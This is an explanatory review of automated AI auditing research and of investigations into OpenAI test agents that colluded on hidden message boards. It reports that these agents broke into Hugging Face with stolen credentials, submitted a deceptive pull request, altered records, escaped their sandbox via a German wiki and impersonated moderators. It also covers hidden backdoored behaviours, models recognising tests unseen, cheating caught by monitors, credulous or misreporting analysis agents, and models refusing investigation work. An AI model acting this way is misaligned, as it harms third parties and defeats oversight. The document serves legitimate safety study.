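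Agents often ignore a tool or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, they never used it. With prefilling, they often supplied words the target would probably have written anyway. The automated versions of these tools do better because the helper model tries many different prompts without relying on the agent to keep going.

A tool can also distract an agent from work it would have done well. Agents with Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. They found the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the one with strong views on animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The tool meant to encourage honesty made targets claim faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

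Even good evidence doesn't help if the agent misunderstands it. One target became much more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this accurately, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another target faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, and the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The connection is easy to see once the behaviour is known, but an agent has to think of the behaviour first.

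A clue is sometimes enough for the agent to find a hidden behaviour. One group of targets opposed AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits of a model from the easiest group. With the sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance, it succeeded in eight. With either automated prefilling or automated text completion, it succeeded in 15.

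In a 2026 follow-up, an independent researcher gave agents running Claude Sonnet a cheap specialist judge: Gemma 2 2B, a small model trained on 413 scored examples to rate how misaligned a response looked. The researcher hoped the judge would shorten the audits by directing the agents to promising leads. The agents used it in every run, but when left to decide for themselves, they almost always used it to score a response they had just obtained while testing their own theory.

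When agents were instructed to use the judge early, success rose from 48% to 60% in a small trial, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the overall gain disappeared in a larger test with 25 runs per behaviour. The judge clearly helped agents find only one behaviour, inserting flaws into code that scores other AI systems. It made them worse at finding the secret loyalty to Russia, which they had often found without it. The judge's training examples had included both behaviours.

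The judge didn't save money either, because the Sonnet agent accounted for at least 97% of each audit's cost and the judge didn't reduce the number of steps the agent took. But an audit cost only about 50 cents, so repeating audits and pooling the findings may be affordable even without a cheaper judge.

### A newer auditor without the training data

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic again audited the model from the human auditing game, this time with a newer auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a new tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences.

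The tool consists of two language models. One receives a list of numbers $h$ representing the target's activity at one point in a text, and writes a description $z$. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, producing $\hat{h}(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee that they are true. The general theme is usually right, but the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text. The researchers therefore look for claims that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them by other methods.

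Agents with this tool could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions that linked this to known reward-model biases. This improves on the human game, where the one team without the data failed.

The researchers benefited from earlier work that had found a feature for reward-model bias at the depth where they read the model's activity. When they trained the tool on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

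More data didn't always help the agents. Those that could search only the general training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could also search the later training data. The agents tended to assume that a fault came from later training and spent most of their effort on that data.

These results aren't directly comparable with the 13% and 42% from 2025, because the auditor, its software and the marking scheme all changed. Models stronger than Sonnet 4.6 may do better still, but AuditBench's results suggest they will also need to choose good tests and interpret unfamiliar clues.

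### Repairing a fault that researchers can measure

Agents have done much better when someone has already defined the failure and built a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on one another's results.

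Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score a method closed. They then combined the $k$ results with a geometric mean:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b} \qquad \text{overall} = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{k} \text{closed}(b)\right)^{1/k}$$

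A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 1% on a third has an ordinary average of about 40% but a geometric mean of only 15%, so an agent can't do well by ignoring one form of the failure. An automatic check also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. In each case, the best method also improved the model's score on an additional benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the behaviour in almost all the Petri audits. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

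The agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which people had submitted any. The 28 human participants had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a direct contest. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents learned from each attempt. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed measurement errors, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. The results show that agents can search through many ideas cheaply. A fair test of research skill would give people the same chance to experiment.

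These agents could use a score to check whether each change had helped. An investigator looking for an unknown fault has no such score, and a false lead can look as promising as a real one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research people can't easily check could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be falsely confident that a model was safe.

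Agents need supervision even when their work has a clear score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents produced. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance. None of the 39 was among the reported methods.

In an early test on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best data brought the model to 65% on an alignment score based on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score, which covers only the ten failures, so the model could have had other faults that the released version didn't.

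### What a clean audit shows

A clean audit, like a clean scan, is only as informative as the auditor is sensitive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular kind of hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the auditor's sensitivity is $s$, the chance that the behaviour is still there after a clean audit is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1 - s)}{0.1\,(1 - s) + 0.9}$$

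The chance falls from 10% to about 4.5% if $s$ is 58%, the rate for AuditBench's best tool. It falls only to about 8% if $s$ is 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest group.

The problem is worse if the model recognises the test, because it may behave well only during the test. Then $s$ could be close to zero, and a clean audit would provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The auditor can't rely on the model's output to show that it has recognised the test.

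Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 showed internal signs of recognising a test but didn't mention it. They produced descriptions of the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation.

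Auditors can best answer the objection by changing how recognisable a test is and checking whether the model's conduct changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to treat a conversation as a test, and the signs of recognition rose and fell as expected. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The signs of recognition fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

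If a model still behaves well as these signs become rarer, recognition is a less plausible explanation for its good behaviour. Recognising a test isn't misconduct in itself, since the model may behave the same way either way. Some tests also seem to raise little suspicion. In an earlier audit, Opus 4.6 showed almost no sign of recognising six of nine alignment evaluations as tests, even without any alteration.

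This reply has limits because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. The measure can show whether recognition of tests has become more or less common, but not how common it is. On one evaluation it missed much of the suspicion the model had openly expressed, probably because the 50 sampled points rarely fell on the relevant passage.

More realistic prompts also don't help if the auditor never creates the conditions that trigger the behaviour. The AuditBench model that praised Anthropic researchers behaved normally with everyone else, and agents using ordinary chat rarely discovered why the user's identity mattered. In automated user sampling, the model wrote the users' messages itself, and some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned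 it.

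## Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident from its records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent attacks a program through one particular weakness and retrieves a secret string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks, while looking for a way to cheat, found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. They soon worked out how to generate the secret strings, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them, and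 spent days looking for ways to fool it. On 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually frank about their methods and the mistakes they found. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal anything.

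### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end it had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the length of the transcripts to that of about 10,000 novels. At 100,000 words a novel and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 32 years of full-time work to read them.

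The team gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to process 10,000 novels in under four minutes.

Much of the work began with sweeps. The team ran twelve, each using GPT-5.6 Sol to scan the full set of transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a person. The model read the transcripts in stretches short enough for its context window. For each stretch, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

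Analysis agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to the surrounding transcript, and wrote reports. Many delegated work to helper agents. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The three people read selected excerpts and tried to check the most important claims.

### Tracing messages and rebuilding the clock

The agents did well when the records could show whether an answer was right. For example, to check whether OpenAI had supplied the transcripts of all the relevant agents, the team picked 100 random messages from the board, excluding pieces of files, and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the author of each one. A person can easily check each match by looking in the transcript for the command that posted the message.

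On the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the 100 messages it tried to trace concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and it could find the authors of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The team's search had missed half of the messages that could be traced, but it had correctly indicated that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI collected a much fuller set for the third visit.

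The team improved the method and reran it on the fuller set. This time the agent found the exact command behind 93 of 100 messages and identified a likely author for six more. In most of those six cases, the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's computing environment reset. The agent found no author for the remaining message.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for the first figure and about 86% to 97% for the second. These results are consistent with a separate estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the activity. Because the messages were sampled from one board, the figures don't cover communication by other routes, and the team knew there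 had been a small amount of it.

The order of events was another problem, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. An analysis agent wrote a program to find places where an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. The program then estimated the times in between by counting entries. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at entry $a$ and the time $t_b$ at entry $b$, the estimate for an entry $i$ between them is

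$$t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 240. The formula puts entry 230 at 14:07:30. It assumes that every entry takes the same time, so it is wrong when one command is slow. If the command at entry 201 took eight minutes, entry 202 came after 14:08, but the formula puts it at 14:00:30.

To test the method, the team hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easier to estimate from each other.

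OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the program had found in the transcript were right to within a few seconds, and the ten estimated times were right to within a few minutes. Twenty actions are too few to reveal rare errors, and Wijk and colleagues warn that some times near the start or end of a transcript could be off by hours. The dates and rough order of the main events are much more reliable than a claim that one agent acted shortly before another.

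Some results from sorting the message board were also easy to confirm. With AI help, the team wrote text-matching rules that identified about 1.05 million of the 1.2 million entries as pieces of 5,855 files. The team reassembled and decoded 4,489 of these files. A file that opens properly is good evidence that the rules grouped its pieces correctly.

### Errors in the analysis

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure for an early draft. Another compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences it had made up. Agents in the incident had altered small parts of some records. The sweep for these alterations flagged 96 transcripts but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues expect there are other errors they haven't caught.

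The models also had trouble categorizing messages. An analysis agent drew up 56 categories for the projects that agents discussed on the board, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages into them. Its sorting was very unreliable for two broad kinds of attempt to mislead the scorer, so the team merged them in its charts.

Other results depended on how broadly the model interpreted a definition. In one sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with the evidence of their actions. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some related behaviour.

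One of the main findings, about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, is also less certain than it may appear. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI had said in July that they broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An analysis agent studied 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records for 89. When it had to choose a main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for 30%.

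The two motives overlap so much that a slightly different reading could change many of these choices, which the investigators had no time to inspect in detail. The evidence that nearly all the agents wanted information about the scorer is therefore stronger than the evidence that this mattered most to them.

Smaller sets of results were easier to verify. The sweep for agents that thought of alerting a person returned ten cases, few enough for someone to read them all. Between three and six were genuine, and the agent did not alert anyone in any of those. The sweep's precision was between 30% and 60%, but its sensitivity is unknown.

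The analysis agents did worse with a completely open question. When the team asked one to search the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims didn't hold up, though it found some real examples of conflict between agents.

Readers could miss even correct findings because the reports were often hard to understand and didn't put the most important points first. Reading a thousand pages at 400 words a page would take about 27 hours, not including time to check anything. On its last visit, the team didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis for three of the twelve sweeps.

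The agents' jargon made checking even harder. Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that code words such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned" often caused problems for the AI analysis. An agent was "poisoned" if it had seen its secret string too early and expected the scorer to disqualify it. An excerpt containing such a word makes little sense without the surrounding text, so a person couldn't quickly confirm an analysis agent's interpretation.

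### The stolen credentials

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft pull request to a private Hugging Face project, and gave it a false, harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the pull request was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call its account "substantially misleading".

The team had a second analysis agent review the behaviour, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. It reasoned that the agent under review had approval "from the board", meaning the message board, and that, as far as that agent knew, the project's owner might have approved. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

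A reader with a grounded view of the case would have relied on a few facts about who could authorise what:

| Fact | What follows |
|---|---|
| The credentials were stolen | Having access to the project didn't mean having permission to use it |
| The assignment was to attack one program through one weakness | Nothing in it covered Hugging Face's systems |
| The "board" was a group of other agents in the same test | They couldn't authorise changes at Hugging Face, and OpenAI hadn't meant them to communicate at all |
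| The description of the change was false | Anyone at Hugging Face who relied on it would have been misled |

If the agent had sincerely believed that the owner agreed, its intentions would look better. But with the owner's agreement, it would not have needed the stolen credentials or the false description, so the analysis agent needed strong evidence before accepting that explanation.

Little of this required specialist knowledge. The analysis agent knew about the approval and gave it undeserved weight, whereas the scanners that mistook CORE-Bench's missing software for a fault lacked a fact about the benchmark's purpose.

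The agents' behavior makes the mistake easier to understand. They had developed their own rules, which assigned owners to shared equipment and let agents veto one another's plans. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and gave up the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed, but that none alerted OpenAI. An investigator has to remember that the board had no authority over Hugging Face, even though it looks like an authority in the transcripts.

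Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous". The investigators worry that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or may overstate how impressive the agents' teamwork was.

A charitable reading can still be right. In another case, an agent chose a method partly because it would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this referred to an automated filter, not to deceiving a person. That is plausible, and a reviewer who treated every such remark as evidence of intent to deceive people would make the opposite mistake.

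Anthropic's auto mode avoids some of this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't simply do the same, because they had to explain how the agents reasoned. But they could have had one judge assess each action from the instructions and tool calls alone, and another assess the reasoning. Disagreements between the judges would have shown where an agent's explanation made its conduct look better.

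### Trusting a model that took part

About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an internal research model. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cooperated in the hacking.

Wijk and colleagues didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected a lie. They also say that reading so many messages between cooperating agents may have made the model more likely to collude. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage. Carelessness and credulity would also explain the known errors.

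The possibility still matters because some kinds of dishonesty would be very hard to catch. Someone can check a model's false claim about a particular message by opening the transcript, but nobody would know to look for a message the model left out. In *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) imagines a model that reads all 1.2 million entries and reports that it found nothing wrong.

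The investigators mostly read excerpts their analysis agents had picked out. They also read some random passages and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed to, which gave them some protection against omissions. A stronger check would be to plant known misdeeds in a few transcripts and count how many the agents report, much as researchers do in auditing games. This would measure omissions from any cause, but agents that recognised the planted cases could report those and still omit real ones.

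This doubt applies to one of the report's more reassuring findings, that the sweeps turned up only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide their actions from people, as opposed to automated checks. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the sweeps could have missed stronger examples, and a credulous or dishonest model would be especially likely to miss them. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which gives the finding some support. OpenAI's own ongoing monitoring for severe deception had also found nothing notable so far.

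### Whether people would have done better

The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, written more useful reports, and judged more accurately how certain each finding was. But they say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available.

These two judgements are compatible because "enough time" could mean decades. The choice in August was between a flawed analysis of nearly all the transcripts and a careful reading of a tiny part of them. A few people reading a small sample would probably have understood the agents in it better, but they could easily have missed how hundreds of agents divided up their work.

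The judgement about human performance comes from experienced researchers who saw the errors at first hand, but no human team analysed the same transcripts with the same instructions, so nobody knows what mistakes people would have made. Some of the errors may have come from the instructions the investigators gave the agents, since results improved somewhat when they changed those instructions. The investigators could also count only the errors they had noticed.

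People make mistakes with such records too. The investigators took some time to notice that their figure was missing data, and the students who labelled LongRCA Bench often disagreed about where a run had gone wrong. A fair test would give people and models the same manageable set of transcripts and mark their answers against an agreed account. Researchers have since tested models on a similar inquiry.

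### Why the main story came so late

Greenblatt jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it depended heavily on AI output. He writes that until almost the end, the team was missing parts of the story it now considers essential.

One of these was the role of a single coordinating agent, whose name began with "PHASEONE". While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the team picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. The team learned about this agent and the overall structure of the projects only on its third visit, and understood much of it only on the last day.

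The models were not solely to blame for the delay, because OpenAI supplied the records in stages:

| Visit | Records available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first. About 200 more transcripts followed, and the full board arrived late on the last day. | A partial draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and the full board | Approximate times, many decoded files and evidence that most of the attack was missing |
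| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A nearly complete record, which revealed the coordinating agent and the main projects |

No investigator, human or AI, could have reconstructed the whole story from the first 80 transcripts. But the team needed most of the last visit to make sense of the fuller set, and clearer reports from the analysis agents might have saved some of that time. The team had only two days with the complete material, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining delay was due to the models and how much to the schedule.

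Safety filters also interfered at first with the team's use of GPT-5.6 Sol on the hacking records, until OpenAI provided a version without them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. Elastic, a security software company, reports that hosted AI models blocked the attack material during that inquiry too. Blocked requests can't be used to judge how well a model would have analysed the evidence.

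The team faced limits on what it could study that better analysis couldn't have overcome. The investigators couldn't question or test the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and withdrawn it from research use. They also saw almost nothing from before 7 July, and the agreed period ended on 13 July, before the agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts".

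The agreement with OpenAI excluded two of the most useful questions: what else the agents might have done, and how training had led to their behaviour. In Steinhardt's terms, the team could learn what happened from the records, but would have needed experiments to answer these questions. Before this investigation, METR had proposed that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data.

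OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mention in the text. They stand by their conclusions, but disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that their wish to avoid discouraging future invitations affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

Greenblatt argues that AI agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand those projects with AI help. He adds that future incidents may be harder to investigate than this one, in which the agents wrote their messages and reasoning in ordinary language, they weren't generally much more capable than people, and the swarm was smaller than some he expects in future.

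His warning about future incidents is reasonable, but one investigation can't establish which ability is growing faster. Some of the difficulties he describes came from incomplete records and a short deadline, which OpenAI could change. Others would remain even with unlimited access, because a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts and had to rely on helpers that might misunderstand their part or leave out important details.

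### Questions nobody had asked

Sloan compares this use of AI to a pantograph, a drawing tool with linked arms that copies a picture at a larger or smaller size. A model can similarly reduce a million messages to a few pages. But a pantograph is simple and predictable, and anyone can see how it works, whereas a language model is nearly the opposite.

He also argues that even if the model were honest, people who only had it answer a list of questions would miss the new questions that occur to them when they read the documents themselves. He considers those new questions especially important in an investigation.

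For example, the investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was in fact an agent. A model asked what happened during that stage could have written a detailed answer without correcting the mistake. To find the mistake, someone had to ask whether PHASEONE was a stage.

The sweeps sometimes led to unexpected findings. One that looked for agents trying to delete or change messages also uncovered a communication channel that the sweep for such channels had missed. In another case, follow-up work on a sweep found a kind of behaviour that the sweep had not picked up, and the team added a new sweep for it. Models can therefore produce findings that raise new questions, but in this investigation the three people still had to notice those findings among more than a thousand pages and decide that they were worth pursuing.

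Sloan wonders whether a simpler model that could read all the incident's records at once would help. This would avoid dividing the records among hundreds of helpers. But the model might still overlook the transcript that mattered, much as models in the LongRCA experiments could miss a decisive step even when it was in their input.

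## A benchmark for investigating incidents

In May and June 2026, other OpenAI agents used a public German wiki as a message board. The researchers who discovered this published a report and the site's logs on 4 September. Within days, another team used both to build a test called MessageBoardAuditBench, described in *How good are slop-vestigators?* (the title borrows Greenblatt's nickname for the Hugging Face inquiry). The team gave models the logs, asked what had happened and why, and compared their answers with the human report.

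### The German wiki

The agents had to answer a series of timed questions about American statistics. According to *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a summary of the report by the technology company noze, each agent worked alone for less than an hour, and its instructions didn't mention other agents. The agents could read the web but weren't supposed to write to it. They found they could edit some old wikis anyway, and settled on DSEWiki, a site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in ten years.

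The agents used the wiki to post answers for one another and ask which questions would come next. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they also discussed how to get out of OpenAI's restricted environment, attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. The researchers found about 18,000 messages under more than 3,700 names. Roughly 17,000 of the messages were on DSEWiki and the rest were on other wikis.

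*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline of the incident. The agents first wrote to DSEWiki on 24 May, and a moderator began removing their pages on 2 June. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, including backup copies of pages they expected to lose. The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst at the start of July.

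Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen wrote the report, mostly working for Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. After the attack on Hugging Face, they searched the internet for traces of other AI agents, without knowing whether there were any. They asked the model Kimi K3 what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to when it was only supposed to read. Its suggestions included early wikis, and its examples of those included the family of software that DSEWiki uses. They found the messages in late August.

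The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, though they couldn't recover all of them. They had no transcripts, so they could read what the agents told one another but not the agents' private reasoning. They published their data with personal information removed and invited others to repeat the analysis.

The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was circumstantial at first. About half the usernames appeared to refer to the company, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. On DSEWiki, 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Visitors from 33 internet addresses linked to OpenAI also viewed the wiki on 26 June. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that the agents were its own, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026),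 so this part of the human report has outside confirmation.

### The task and the score

The benchmark's developers removed the researchers' analysis labels from the logs, because these gave away key information. They replaced 24 blacked-out names with invented ones, which made it possible to see that an agent had impersonated a moderator. They also restored some records that the human report quoted but the published data left out.

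The models had to work out what had happened and write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words for AI safety researchers. They had ten minutes, 30 minutes or two hours, without web access or helper agents. The software showed them how much time and how many words they had left, and made them continue if they tried to finish before using three quarters of the time. The developers evaluated twelve models, with three runs at each time limit.

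To score the results, the developers picked out 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that nobody could have reached from the logs. A judge, Claude Fable 5.1, rated how well each model's report covered each of the remaining 38 findings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The developers then rescaled each rating $s$:

$$\text{credit} = \max(2s - 1,\; 0)$$

A rating of 0.8 becomes 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A rating of 0.5 becomes 0, and so does anything lower.

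The rescaling stops a model from earning much credit with vague statements. Suppose one report fully covers 19 findings and misses the other 19, while another is half right about all 38. Both have an average rating of 0.5. After rescaling, the first report still scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.

The average credit over the 38 findings, called coverage, makes up 70% of the final score. The other 30% is the judge's rating of how well the short summary at the top of the report conveys the main story.

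### Results

The developers report these average combined scores:

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

*How good are slop-vestigators?* says in its opening that top models cover up to 51% of the findings, but this appears to be the combined score, and coverage alone could be different. For example, if Opus 5's summaries had earned an average of 0.65, its coverage would have been about 46%. Even a coverage of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model found half the findings, because ratings of 0.7 on 19 of them and 0.8 on the other 19 would give the same result.

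More time usually helped. Sol scored 29% with ten minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours. Each increase in time added about ten points, so Sol might have scored higher still with more than two hours. But Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. With only three runs at each time limit, that could be chance.

The small number of runs also makes the ranking uncertain. Opus 5's best run scored 56.7%. If that was one of the three runs behind its average, the other two averaged 48.9%, almost the same as Sol's score.

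Refusals also complicate the comparison. Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate, so the developers could use it only as the judge. Opus 5 refused partway through two of its three 30-minute runs and all three of its two-hour runs, and each time the software handed the work to Opus 4.8. Sol's 48.6% is a two-hour score, so the table probably compares two-hour runs. If so, the top score came from Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 together.

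The models also ran in different software. OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, which those companies built for their own models, while the others ran in a simpler general-purpose program. Sol cost more and scored lower at the two longer time limits when the developers ran it in the simpler program. Gemini 3.8 Flash might therefore have done better in software designed for it, though the developers made this comparison only with Sol.

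### Choosing what to report

The 3,000-word limit allows about 79 words for each of the 38 findings, so a model that knew the list could have included them all. The models didn't know the list and had to decide which facts to include.

Astra seems to have been worse at choosing which facts to report than at finding them. After the models submitted their reports, the developers asked some of them for a longer, 5,000-word version. Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points, twice the gain of the next most improved model, so it had apparently found some important facts and left them out of the shorter report. The developers ran this test only on models outside Claude Code, so it doesn't show whether the Claude models had the same problem.

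Poor selection explains only part of Astra's low score. Six more points of coverage, equivalent to a little over two full findings, would raise its combined score by 4.2 points to 42.6% if the summary rating stayed the same. That is still six points below Sol's score with the shorter report.

The word limit came from a mistake. The developers wanted to match the length of the human report, so they asked an agent to count the words in the report, excluding quotations. The agent stopped counting partway through and arrived at about 2,500. The relevant part of the report has about 5,000 words of prose, plus about 4,000 words of quotations and other evidence. The developers later acknowledged that a limit of 5,000 words or more might have been better. They still think it is worth measuring the ability to select what to include, because people who read audit reports are likely to be short of time.

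A model can't choose well what to include by counting how often something appears in the logs. The visits from OpenAI's addresses left very few records compared with 17,000 edits, but they are relevant to whether the company knew what its agents were doing. Someone who looks only for the most common kinds of activity would probably leave them out.

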